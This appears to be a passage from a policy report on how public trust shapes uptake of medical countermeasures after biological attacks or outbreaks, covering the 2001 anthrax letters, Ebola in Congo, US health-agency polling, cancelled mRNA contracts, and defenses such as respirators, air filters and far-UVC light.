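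Yet this distrust does not seem to have determined who finished the antibiotics. Brentwood workers finished slightly more often than Senate staff, 58% of whom took the full course. Among the 54 people Stein and colleagues interviewed, those who finished and those who quit had similar opinions of the official response. Their own doctors' advice mattered far more. All but one of those whose doctor told them to follow the official advice did so, compared with fewer than one in five of those whose doctor was vague or disagreed with it. The sample was small, and people were recalling conversations from about 18 months earlier, but the difference is large.

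Distrust probably mattered more for the vaccine. In December 2001, the CDC offered people another 40 days of antibiotics, with or without three doses of anthrax vaccine. The vaccine was investigational for this use, so anyone who wanted it had to give formal consent and join a follow-up study. *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) reports that Florida officials recommended antibiotics to 1,114 people, three of whom accepted the vaccine. Nationwide, about 200 people took it, or 2% of those advised to take antibiotics.

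*Revisiting the anthrax attacks* (2009) describes interviews and focus groups with 65 postal workers, some of whom feared becoming "guinea pigs." This fear had some basis, since UPI (2003) reported that many workers learned only from journalists that the CDC had been studying them. Workers also had other good reasons to decline the vaccine: nobody knew how much it would help after exposure, health agencies disagreed about recommending it, and two months had passed without the workers falling ill. A 100-day vaccine, by contrast, would probably arrive while the danger was still growing.

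### Military anthrax vaccination

Service members had been arguing about the same anthrax vaccine since 1998, when the Pentagon began a compulsory program intended to cover all 2.4 million of them. The vaccine had been licensed since 1970, but critics doubted that the evidence showed it protected against inhaled anthrax. Inspectors had also found problems at the factory. The chairman of a U.S. House subcommittee considered the concerns about safety and efficacy "legitimate." The great majority of service members obeyed the order to take the vaccine, but hundreds refused, and the services fined, discharged or court-martialed many of them. Some pilots in the National Guard and Reserve left their units over it.

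In 2003, six people sued anonymously in *Doe v. Rumsfeld* to stop the military's compulsory anthrax vaccination. Federal law bars the military from giving its members an investigational drug without their consent, unless the president waives the rule. That December, Judge Emmet Sullivan found that the vaccine was investigational when used against inhaled anthrax, and he halted compulsory vaccination. Eight days later, the FDA declared that the vaccine's license covered inhaled anthrax. In October 2004, Sullivan threw out that decision because the agency had not properly sought public comment, and he stopped the program again.

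The Pentagon then asked for an emergency authorization, which the FDA granted in January 2005. Sullivan let vaccination resume on the condition that service members could refuse without punishment, and about half refused. The FDA reissued its decision in December 2005 after public comment. In late 2006, the Pentagon announced that vaccination would again be compulsory for troops going to the Middle East and South Korea.

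The vaccine and the kind of people receiving it were the same before and after the ruling, so the refusals in 2005 show how much reluctance the orders had concealed. Those who refused had military training, and their country had suffered an anthrax attack only a few years earlier. But nobody had used anthrax against American troops, so many may have thought the danger remote. The dispute also shows that compulsion can achieve high uptake while a court decides whether it is lawful, but that an adverse ruling can end the compulsion immediately.

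### What people say they would do in an attack

Surveys suggest that people become more willing to be vaccinated as the danger gets closer. In a Harvard poll in late 2002, 61% of Americans said they would take smallpox vaccine as a precaution, 75% if there were cases in the United States, and 88% if there were cases in their own community. Doctors' choices had at least as much influence. As a precaution, 73% said they would get vaccinated if their own doctor and most others were doing so, but only 21% would if many doctors were refusing. In the vaccination campaign that began soon after the poll, most of the health workers who were offered the vaccine refused it.

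Even 88% may be too optimistic. A 2004 study by the New York Academy of Medicine took people through a hypothetical smallpox attack in more detail. Only about two-fifths said they would go to a public vaccination site when told to, partly because many worried about catching smallpox from other people there.

A later poll asked 1,852 adults how they would respond to a worst-case anthrax attack in which officials asked a whole city to collect antibiotics within 48 hours. *Public Response to an Anthrax Attack* (SteelFisher, Blendon and colleagues, 2012) reports that 88% of white, 91% of Hispanic and 93% of African American respondents were likely to collect the pills. Of those, only 68% to 77%, depending on the group, would start taking them right away. Multiplying the two shares for each group gives 63% to 68% who would do both. Most of those who would collect the pills but not start them planned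 to wait for symptoms, which could be too late with inhaled anthrax.

Those figures are very close to those in Connecticut, where 94% collected the pills and 68% started them. The match may be partly luck, since only 13% of the people contacted took part in the poll and the Connecticut workers had heard that the first tests were negative. The poll was also about a ten-day supply, so it doesn't show whether people would keep taking the pills for 60 days.

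Black Americans were the group most likely to collect the pills, but 30% of those who would collect them planned to keep them for later, compared with 20% of white respondents. Planners would miss this difference if they counted only the people who collected pills. SteelFisher and colleagues link Black Americans' distrust of the 2001 vaccine partly to the memory of the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

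### Ebola in eastern Congo

The Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 infected 3,470 people and killed 2,287 of them, or 66%. Health workers gave an effective vaccine free to patients' contacts and to the contacts of those contacts. Distrust persisted, which suggests that the severity of a disease is not enough to remove it.

But people in the region had lived through decades of massacres that neither the government nor UN peacekeepers had prevented, and many asked why the world had come only for Ebola. In September 2018, Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed 961 adults in the cities of Beni and Butembo. Fewer than a third trusted local authorities to act in their interest, and about a quarter believed the outbreak was not real. People with little trust in institutions were less willing to accept the vaccine or seek care at a clinic. In December,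 the electoral commission cited Ebola and insecurity and postponed the presidential vote in both cities until after the new president was due to take office. Protesters then attacked an Ebola center in Beni. In April 2019, armed men killed a WHO doctor, Richard Mouzoko, at a hospital in Butembo, in one of hundreds of attacks on the response.

Even so, WHO reported that more than 90% of people offered the vaccine accepted it. This is the best evidence for the severity objection, because people who knew a patient could see what the disease did. But the figure leaves out everyone who avoided the vaccination teams, and distrust did harm mostly by keeping people from being offered the vaccine at all. Many new patients had not been on any list of contacts, so nobody had offered them a dose. Some families hid sick relatives, and violence stopped vaccination for days at a time.

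The response faced other obstacles besides distrust. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, accused WHO of rationing the vaccine too tightly, and armed groups would have made parts of the region dangerous in any case. The outbreak still ended in June 2020, after more than 300,000 people had been vaccinated. A disease that spreads through the air would leave much less time to gain people's trust.

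### Who made it?

A natural outbreak may start arguments about blame, but an attack has a culprit, and finding that person can take years. More than a year after the anthrax letters, the chairman of a House hearing, *Stamping Out Anthrax in Postal Facilities*, said it was still a mystery whether the attack was domestic or foreign. Investigators pursued one scientist, Steven Hatfill, for years, and the government later paid him millions of dollars to settle a lawsuit. In 2008, the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the culprit. Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory who had worked on anthrax vaccines, had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011, a National Research Council panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

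The FBI suggested that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher, carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks partly to revive his failing vaccine program. After another attack, anyone who claims that a countermeasure's developer created the need for it can cite this official explanation of the most serious biological attack in recent American history.

AI would give people more parties to blame. They might suspect a hostile state, a laboratory accident, or a company whose model helped the attacker. If the company's models also helped to design the vaccine, some people would suspect it of profiting from both the attack and the vaccine. Those who already think that warnings about AI and biology are marketing might conclude that the attack was staged. These are guesses, but in a 2023 YouGov poll, about two-thirds of Americans already thought that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory. It is less clear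 that such beliefs reduce vaccine uptake, because a person can blame a laboratory for a disease and still want protection from it.

### Campaigns against the remedy

An attacker who has released a pathogen can also try to persuade people to refuse the vaccine. Governments have already spread false stories about disease and vaccines, even when there was no attack. In the 1980s, Soviet intelligence spread the story that the US Army had created AIDS at Fort Detrick, the base where Ivins worked. In 2021, a marketing agency with links to Russia offered French and German influencers money to tell their followers that Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine was deadly. Several influencers published the offer instead, and the campaign attracted little support.

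In June 2024, Reuters reported that the Pentagon, too, had run a covert campaign against China's COVID-19 vaccine, from 2020 until mid-2021, partly in response to Chinese claims that Americans had brought the virus to Wuhan. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X, many posing as Filipinos, that attacked Chinese vaccines, tests and masks. China's vaccine was the first available in the Philippines. The campaign later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it spread claims among Muslims that the vaccine contained pork gelatin and that their religion might forbid it.

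Nobody has measured how many people the Pentagon's campaign deterred from getting vaccinated. The Philippines had vaccinated few people by mid-2021, but it was also short of doses, and a scare over a dengue vaccine in 2017 had already damaged confidence. The disclosure of the campaign may do more lasting harm than the posts did, because when American officials next warn that a foreign power is lying about a vaccine, people abroad can reply that the Pentagon did the same.

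The evidence from Pakistan is firmer. In 2011, newspapers revealed that the CIA had used a fake hepatitis B vaccination campaign to hunt for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the story to discredit vaccination in general. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann compared vaccination rates across districts before and after the disclosure. Rates fell by 12% to 20% for each additional standard deviation of support for Islamist parties. The propaganda was based on a true story and worked where people already distrusted the United States.

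AI makes such campaigns cheaper. In a 2024 experiment by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, 24% of Americans who had read no article on the subject agreed with claims taken from real foreign propaganda. The share was 47% among those who read the original articles and 44% among those who read versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Agreeing with an article in a survey is very different from refusing a vaccine during an epidemic, and frightened people may pay more attention to their own doctors than to strangers online. But an attacker who knows which disease is coming can prepare messages before health officials have identified it.

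## How much trust remains, and can its loss stop countermeasures from being made?

About half of Americans trust the CDC, far fewer than in 2020, although around four in five still consider the measles and polio vaccines safe. Distrust can keep a vaccine from being developed if governments stop funding it or companies expect too few people to take it. In 2025 the US government cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects, and a senior official cited public distrust as a reason. But few Americans considered mRNA unsafe, so the decision reflected the distrust of a political movement in power more than general public opinion.

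### Trust in US health agencies

In a KFF (2026) survey of 1,426 US adults from January 13 to 20, 2026, 47% had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust in the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines. KFF's president contrasted this with 85% six years earlier, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the early question was about information on the new coronavirus and the later ones were about vaccines, as a July summary of polling trends by KFF (2026) explains. But much of the fall is real. On the vaccine question alone, trust among Democrats dropped from 88% in September 2023 to 55%.

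*One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that half trusted the CDC's recommendations to improve health "a great deal" or "somewhat" between March 19 and April 1, down from 77% a year earlier. Strong trust fell the most, from 38% to 12%. More adults trusted state health agencies (66%, down from 80%) and local ones (70%, down from 82%).

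In spring 2025, KFF's figure for trust in the CDC was already only about 60%, while the Harvard poll's was 77%. Harvard's question was easier to answer favorably, because "somewhat" is a weaker claim than "a fair amount" and general health advice is less contentious than vaccines. Neither poll shows that half the country would refuse a vaccine the CDC recommended, since many people decide with their own doctor.

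KFF's January poll also covered the judgments that an emergency authorization depends on. Only 46% of respondents had at least some confidence in federal health agencies to ensure that vaccines are safe and effective, and 34% thought the agencies could act without outside interference.

### How trust changes with the party in power

The two polls rank the parties in opposite order. The 2020 and 2025 KFF figures below come from CIDRAP and the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*.

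| Poll and subject | Democrats who trust the CDC | Republicans who trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| KFF, March 2020, coronavirus information | about 85% | about 90% |
| KFF, April 2025, vaccine information | about 70% | 51% |
| KFF, January 2026, vaccine information | 55% | 43% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont, spring 2025, health recommendations | 92% | 63% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont, spring 2026, health recommendations | 34% | 67% |

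The difference in subject probably explains most of this. A Republican may like the CDC's new leaders and their advice on food while doubting what the agency publishes about vaccines. A Democrat may rely on the CDC's information about measles but reject anything its new leaders recommend. The Harvard poll also began three days after a judge blocked the administration's changes to childhood vaccination, so the dispute was fresh in people's minds.

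A change of government seems able to destroy trust in the CDC much faster than it restores it. Democrats lost trust after Kennedy took over HHS, while Republicans regained almost none of what they had lost during the pandemic. Republicans' trust rose by four points in the Harvard poll and fell by eight in KFF's. If each party simply trusted the CDC when its own side ran it, Republican gains would have roughly offset Democratic losses and the national figure would have held steady.

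Kennedy predicted that cutting the number of routine childhood vaccines would "rebuild trust in public health." Among the half of adults who had heard about the change, 53% told KFF it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14% said it made them trust the agencies more. Supporters of Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), the movement Kennedy leads, split almost evenly, 28% to 27%. People may answer such a question to show whether they approve of the policy, regardless of whether their trust has changed. The Harvard poll avoids that problem by comparing separate samples taken a year apart, and it found a steep fall in trust.

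### Confidence in old vaccines and new ones

Opinion of vaccines has held up better than opinion of the agencies. When KFF interviewed another 1,328 adults from September 16 to 21, 2026, eight in ten thought the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine outweigh its risks, as did 76% of Republican-leaning parents, according to CIDRAP's *Poll*.

In October, Gallup found that 72% of adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for parents to vaccinate their children, up from 69% in 2024 but down from 84% in 2019 and 94% in 2001 (Walker, 2026, *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers*). Brenan (2026), in *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up*, presents the slight recovery as part of a long decline, and a three-point rise could easily be chance. Walker also puts the share of Republicans who gave either answer at 27%, which can't be right.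 About 45% of adults are Republicans or lean that way, so the national figure could not have exceeded 67% even if everyone else had agreed. The 27% is probably the share of Republicans who answered "extremely," which was 52% in 2019.

Whether Americans think less of vaccines than before the pandemic depends on the poll question. In the Harvard poll, 57% called childhood vaccines "very safe," down from 70% in 2022 but slightly above the 54% of 2019. The finding in the title of YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026) comes from a poll conducted November 20 to 23.

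People have more doubts about vaccine safety testing than about whether vaccines work. In a late-2025 survey of more than 5,100 adults by the Pew Research Center (2025), 63% were highly confident that childhood vaccines, most of which have been in use for decades, prevent serious illness. Only 53% were as confident that the vaccines had gone through enough safety testing, according to CIDRAP's *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides*.

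Trust in the COVID-19 vaccine is a closer guide to how people might see a new product, and it has fallen. In KFF's September poll, 39% of adults were confident that the vaccine is safe during pregnancy, down from 53% in May 2022. Confidence fell 17 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so party loyalty can't explain the decline.

Many people who distrust the CDC still accept compulsory vaccination for school. In the Harvard poll, 77% of adults, including majorities in each party, thought parents should have to vaccinate their children before they attend. States set these rules, and most Americans grew up with them. This acceptance is legitimacy in the sense used here, and it has survived a sharp fall in trust in the CDC, whose advice the rules largely follow. A requirement for a new vaccine would not have the same long history.

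### Trust outside the United States

In 2018, the Wellcome Global Monitor surveyed more than 140,000 people in some 140 countries, and 79% agreed that vaccines are safe. Agreement was 95% in South Asia and 92% in eastern Africa, but only 59% in western Europe and 50% in eastern Europe. In France, a third disagreed. The most skeptical places were often rich countries where hardly anyone had seen the diseases that vaccines prevent.

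Opinion then worsened in much of the world. UNICEF reported in 2023 that the share of people who considered vaccines important for children had fallen during the pandemic in 52 of the 55 countries studied. It fell by more than a third in South Korea, Japan, Ghana, Senegal and Papua New Guinea, but held steady or rose in China, India and Mexico. Confidence can fall quickly. In the Philippines, the share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% in 2015 to 21% in 2018, after a scare over a dengue vaccine.

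Low trust in a government doesn't always extend to its work in an emergency. In a 2023 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 30 countries, most of them European, 39% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, but 53% expected it to be ready to protect lives in a large-scale emergency.

Surveys in Africa show how much the wording matters. In late 2020, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention asked 15,000 people in 15 countries whether they would take a COVID-19 vaccine if it were safe and effective. On average 79% said they would, ranging from 59% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to 94% in Ethiopia. Around the same time, the research network Afrobarometer asked people in five West African countries how likely they were to try to get vaccinated, without that assurance. Six in ten said they were unlikely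 to, and only 31% trusted their government to make sure a vaccine was safe. The first survey asked people to assume the vaccine was safe and effective, so their answers did not depend on trusting anyone about that.

### What stated intentions predict

In June 2021, KFF re-interviewed people it had surveyed that January about the new COVID-19 vaccines. By then, 92% of those who had wanted a vaccine as soon as possible had been vaccinated, compared with 54% of those who had planned to wait and see and 24% of those who had said they would get one only if required or not at all. Stated intentions therefore predicted behavior over six months well for people who were eager or unwilling, but not for the undecided.

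Answers to polls about a future vaccine mainly reflect the threat people imagine. In a Harvard poll in September 2009, during the influenza pandemic, 40% of US adults were "absolutely certain" they would get the H1N1 vaccine, but only about 23% eventually did. The vaccine was scarce until after the autumn wave had peaked, and by then people had learned that the disease was fairly mild for most. Polls taken in 2020, before the COVID-19 vaccines arrived, underestimated how many people would get a first dose, since the danger kept growing and people saw friends get vaccinated safely.

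The closest thing to a worldwide poll on the next vaccine is a survey by Jeffrey Lazarus and colleagues of 23,000 adults in 23 countries in October 2023. After their experience of the pandemic, 60.8% said they were more willing to get vaccinated against other diseases and 23.1% said they were less willing. These results are encouraging, but the question did not specify a disease or vaccine, and respondents did not have to act on their answers.

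Attitudes can also worsen without much immediate change in behavior. Gallup's measure of the importance of childhood vaccines fell by 15 points between 2019 and 2024, while MMR coverage among kindergartners fell by less than three, from about 95% to 92.5%. The smaller drop is partly due to school vaccine requirements, though KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) notes that exemptions are rising. KFF's Liz Hamel told The Spokesman-Review that researchers do not yet know whether the "slight cracks" in young parents' confidence will affect their decisions. But measles spreads so easily that a few points of coverage matter. The United States had recorded 2,134 cases by June 2026, compared with 2,288 in all of 2025, according to CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large ‘malleable middle’ on vaccine misinformation* (2026).

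### Trust in AI companies

If AI helps cause an outbreak or design the vaccine against it, public opinion of the companies involved may matter too. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 31% of Americans trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023, but only 3% chose "a lot." Across 25 countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed in spring 2025, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China.

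Using AI tools may reduce this distrust. According to KFF's July summary, few Americans trust AI tools to provide reliable health information, but most of those who have used them for that purpose do. Trust could also lead to use, since people who distrust chatbots are less likely to ask them about their health. None of these surveys covered vaccines designed with AI, and patients may care much more about who tested a vaccine than about what software its makers used.

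### The cancelled mRNA projects

The bottleneck is political when governments won't fund or allow a countermeasure, whether or not the public would accept it. On August 5, 2025, HHS announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for countermeasures that have no ordinary market. HHS ended contracts with Emory University and the company Tiba Biotech, removed mRNA work from several other contracts, and turned down proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi, among others. It let a few late-stage projects finish. In May it had cancelled awards of about $766 million to Moderna, mainly for vaccines against influenza strains that could cause a pandemic.

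Kennedy justified the cancellation by saying that mRNA vaccines don't protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. He wanted the money to go to vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate, and HHS had already announced a $500 million program based on whole, inactivated viruses. Critics replied that the mRNA vaccines had protected against severe COVID-19 for much longer than against infection. They also argued that mRNA vaccines are faster to develop. The first volunteer received Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, while makers of whole-virus vaccines have to grow the virus in bulk first. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, called the cancellation the most dangerous public health decision he had seen in 50 years.

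A week later in The Washington Post, Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, gave a different reason. He called mRNA a promising technology but argued that it had failed to earn the public's trust and so could not serve its purpose in an emergency. He was using the demand form of the bottleneck claim to argue for cutting supply.

Kennedy could cite the low uptake of that season's COVID-19 vaccine as a sign of distrust, but it is weak evidence of what people would do in a new pandemic. The public had not turned against mRNA technology either. KFF found in April 2025 that few adults considered mRNA vaccines unsafe and about half didn't know enough to judge. Kennedy had also helped create the distrust that existed when, in 2021, he called the COVID-19 vaccine the deadliest ever made.

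Even if Bhattacharya was right about trust, his conclusion doesn't follow. In the earlier comparison, the fast vaccine prevented about as many infections with 50% uptake as the slow one did with 80%. A government that expected many people to refuse mRNA would have good reason to also fund a second technology as an alternative for them. It would have much less reason to give up the mRNA doses that half the population would still want in the first months.

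The cancellations slowed this work but did not end it. In December 2025, CEPI agreed to contribute up to $54.3 million to a final-stage trial of Moderna's H5N1 vaccine. Moderna has also built factories in Britain, Canada and Australia under long-term agreements with their governments. The FDA approved its seasonal mRNA flu vaccine in 2026. The loss is therefore greatest for vaccines against threats that have not yet appeared, for which a government is often the only customer.

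Some state legislators wanted to go further than HHS. In 2025, an Idaho bill proposed a ten-year moratorium on "gene therapy immunizations", an Iowa bill would have fined people who gave such vaccines, and a Minnesota bill classed mRNA products as weapons of mass destruction. None became law that year. Montana's Republican-majority House rejected a ban 66 to 34. These bills are better evidence of a small group's determination than of what even conservative legislatures will accept.

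### A dispute over who may recommend vaccines

In June 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the CDC on who should get which vaccine. He did so to "re-establish public confidence" in vaccine science, as PhillyVoice reports, and promised that the committee would no longer be a "rubber stamp" for industry. On January 5, 2026, the CDC cut the number of diseases for which it recommends routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11.

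The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, Judge Brian Murphy found that the changes probably broke the law on how agencies make policy (CIDRAP, *Federal judge blocks Kennedy’s changes to childhood vaccine policy*). He suspended the new schedule, the appointments and every vote the new members had taken (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*, 2026). He also faulted the new committee for lacking balance and expertise in immunization (California Insider, *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel*). Government lawyers had argued that courts had no authority to review Kennedy's choices. In June, the Justice Department complained in its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system."

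On August 10, President Trump responded with an executive order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026). It recommends vaccinating all children against 11 diseases, splitting MMR into three injections and giving childhood vaccines at separate visits where possible. It also advises states to reconsider their school vaccine requirements and directs the Attorney General to support lawsuits against state laws that conflict with parental or religious rights. Doctors objected, but ABC7 Los Angeles' *Doctors push back on Trump executive order to change childhood vaccine schedule* (2026) predicted little immediate effect on access. According to News From The States, officials acknowledged that nobody sells single-disease versions of MMR in the United States. In October, the changes to the schedule were still blocked in court.

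The order's main argument is that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any comparable country, and that most such countries achieve high vaccination rates through "public trust and education" instead of mandates. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), counts at least 84 doses in 2024, up from 23 in 1980. The 2024 total counts each component of a combined injection separately, and the number of injections was 57. The comparison with other countries is fair but incomplete. Countries may manage without mandates because people there already trust the health service, and dropping requirements would not by itself create that trust. According to KFF's analysis, the shorter list makes the United States an outlier in the other direction.

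For biodefense, the vacancy at the committee may matter more than the list. ARY News' *COVID shots, newer vaccines in limbo* describes how the ruling left updated COVID-19 vaccines and some newer products without a clear route to a recommendation. Whether insurers must pay for a vaccine, and in many states whether pharmacists may give it, has depended on ACIP's advice. In December 2020, the committee endorsed Pfizer's vaccine the day after FDA authorized it. If its membership had been in doubt then, people who wanted the vaccine could have faced bills or delays even at a pharmacy with plenty of doses. In a declared emergency, an HHS secretary can get around part of this, for instance by authorizing pharmacists directly. But half the country might then regard the recommendation as political, and a court might suspend it.

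The committee's future remains uncertain. HHS renewed its charter in April with wording that suggests its priorities may change, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026). Medical societies and groups of states have begun to publish their own recommendations. Doctors can follow these instead, but in an outbreak, neighboring states could receive conflicting advice about the same vaccine.

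### Leaving the World Health Organization

On January 20, 2025, Trump ered the United States to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. He cited the agency's mishandling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the influence of member states over it, and he objected to paying far more than China. Critics of the withdrawal often agree that WHO was too slow to challenge China in early 2020, but they argue that leaving deprives the United States of early information about outbreaks and of influence over the network that shares flu samples and chooses vaccine strains.

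Developers can't start work on a vaccine until they have the pathogen's genetic sequence, so a delay in sharing samples would push back the start of the 100 days. Scientists also share sequences directly and through public databases, as they did in January 2020, which limits the harm. The US withdrawal from WHO was not a response to popular demand. In a 2024 Pew survey, about six in ten Americans thought their country benefited from membership, although most Republicans disagreed.

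### Did distrust cause these decisions?

Distrust among Republicans came before the decisions. It grew between 2020 and 2024, during disputes over closures and mandates that also led states to limit health officials' powers. Kennedy brought his supporters into Trump's coalition in August 2024, and the Senate confirmed him as health secretary the following February, 52 to 48. Without the anger of the pandemic years, a president would have been unlikely to choose someone known for attacking vaccines. Distrust among Democrats mostly came after the decisions, and the officials' own actions are the most likely cause.

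The general public did not ask for these policies. In the Harvard poll, 58% opposed reducing the childhood vaccine schedule. In KFF's September poll, 59% had heard little or nothing about the latest attempt to change it. In the same poll, 40% expected the changes to harm children's health, while 12% expected a benefit. Most voters in 2024 had other concerns, and hardly any can have been thinking about BARDA's contracts. Even among MAHA supporters, 77% were confident that the MMR vaccine is safe. Still, officials had some public support, since 42% of adults favored a shorter schedule.

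Indifference probably contributed as much as distrust to the cancellation of the mRNA projects. Few people know they benefit from a program that prepares for an attack that has not happened, so a minister can cancel it without much political opposition. A few more senators willing to oppose the nomination, or contracts that were harder to cancel, might have saved the projects, while a ten-point rise in average trust in vaccines might not have.

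In other cases, wider public alarm did come first. Japan's government stopped recommending the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine in June 2013, after news reports of girls who had developed chronic pain and other symptoms following vaccination. By giving in to public fear, the government appeared to confirm it. The vaccine stayed free, but uptake fell from about 70% to below 1%. Studies found no sign that the vaccine had caused the symptoms, but the government did not resume its recommendation until 2022.

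Distrust can also help drive a company to drop a vaccine. GlaxoSmithKline withdrew the only human vaccine against Lyme disease in 2002, about three years after its US launch, because sales had collapsed. Some patients blamed it for arthritis and sued, although the FDA had found no evidence of a causal link. The vaccine also needed three doses and had only a lukewarm official recommendation, so distrust was not the sole cause. Americans then went more than two decades without a replacement. A later government can sign new contracts within weeks, but it takes much longer to rebuild a research team or persuade a company to return to a market it left at a loss.

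## Which defenses need the least public trust?

The defenses that need the least public trust are the ones most people never notice, such as screening DNA orders, sequencing sewage and filtering indoor air. Unlike vaccines, they don't depend on persuading each person individually. They still need political support, because someone has to authorize them, pay for them and keep them running for years. They also don't provide enough protection against the most dangerous pathogens without respirators and medicine.

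### What each defense requires of people

The table below applies five tests. The number of people who must act matters because each of them may refuse. People tend to be warier of measures that enter the body. If they can refuse a measure individually, it covers fewer people, and if they can't, those who object may fight it politically. Collecting data raises the question of who else will use it. Finally, people need more trust in experts when they can't see the harms for themselves. Anyone can tell when a respirator hurts their nose and take it off, but only careful studies would show whether a lamp slowly damages eyes.

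| Defense | Who must act | Does anything enter the body? | Can a person refuse it? | Data collected | Are its harms visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | Every wearer, for whole shifts | No | Yes | None | Yes, mostly discomfort |
| Indoor air filters | Building owners | No | Only by leaving the building | None | Yes, mostly noise and cost |
| Far-UVC light | Building owners | Light reaches skin and eyes | Only by leaving the building | None | Not if damage is slow |
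| Wastewater sequencing | Officials and laboratory staff | No | Hardly | Pooled genetic material | False alarms are, misuse of data may not be |
| Contact-tracing apps | Most of the population | No | Yes, unless places require it | Who was near whom | No, misuse can stay hidden |
| DNA synthesis screening | DNA companies and their customers | No | Customers may find another supplier | Orders and customers' identities | Mostly to researchers, as delays |
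| Vaccines | Most of the population, once or a few times | Yes | Yes, unless required | Vaccination records | Common ones are, rare ones are not |
| Drugs | Patients, or everyone exposed | Yes | Usually | Medical records | Common ones are, rare ones are not |

These tests don't measure how well a defense works. Wastewater sequencing does well on most of them, but it protects nobody until people act on the results.

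### Respirators and air filters

Air leaks around the edges of a surgical mask, whereas a respirator seals against the face and filters nearly all the air the wearer inhales. *Elastomeric* respirators have a reusable rubber-like facepiece with replaceable filters. They are standard in many industries but rare in health care, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

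Patel and colleagues, the RAND team, want the United States to have one for each of its roughly 16 million vital workers, the people who keep food, water, power and hospitals going. These respirators would also filter exhaled air, so that an infected wearer protects everyone else. The team calculated how much protection such workers would need against a pathogen near the worst case. An infected person releases 10,000 infectious particles an hour, and inhaling a single one is enough to infect. To keep heavily exposed workers safe through the outbreak:

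inward protection × outward protection × air changes per hour ≥ 100,000

An inward protection factor of 200 means that the wearer inhales 1/200 of the particles they would inhale without the respirator. If every respirator achieves a factor of 200 both inward and outward, the two multiply to 40,000, and the room needs 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour, a measure that counts filtration and germicidal light as well as fresh air. In an hour, one equivalent air change removes or inactivates about 63% of airborne pathogens, and 2.5 remove or inactivate about 92%.

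Equipping all vital workplaces with portable filters would take about 10 million units. Patel and colleagues estimate that these would cost $500 million if the government buys them over several years and $1 billion if it buys them quickly. Respirators would cost $400 million to $800 million.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what happens when people don't wear their respirators properly.

| Who wears a respirator | Combined protection | Air changes needed per hour |
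|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all the time | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| Everyone except infected people | 200 | 500 |
| Everyone, 90% of the time | About 92 | About 1,100 |
| Nobody | 1 | 100,000 |

Someone who takes off a respirator for a tenth of a shift inhales far more during that tenth than during the rest, which cuts the protection factor from 200 to about 10. A US operating room typically has about 20 air changes an hour, so no practical ventilation system could make up for even modest lapses. US regulators assign these respirators a factor of only 10, to allow for poor fit. The National Academies' *Frameworks for Protecting Workers and the Public from Inhalation Hazards* (2022) cautions that respirators give full protection only to people who have had a fit test and training, which few members of the public have had.

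Patel and colleagues propose measuring how much protection untrained workers get in practice. They would also test the whole system on isolated military bases during outbreaks of ordinary respiratory viruses. If the system failed there, it would also fail against their worst-case pathogen, but success would be much weaker evidence because ordinary respiratory viruses are far less contagious than that pathogen.

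### Germicidal light and vapors

Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, which inactivates viruses and bacteria in the air. Ordinary germicidal lamps, at 254 nanometers, can burn skin and eyes, so installers enclose them or point them at the upper part of the room. The dead outer layer of skin and the surface of the eye absorb most far-UVC light, so the lamps can in principle shine directly on people.

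In a room-sized test chamber, Ewan Eadie and colleagues found in 2022 that far-UVC cut airborne bacteria by 98%, as much as 184 air changes an hour would. Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues tested ordinary germicidal lamps in four Australian care homes and found about 9% fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Residents also met in rooms without lamps and had close contact with staff, so the trial doesn't show that the lamps failed to clean the air. But it does suggest that test chamber results overstate the benefit in occupied buildings.

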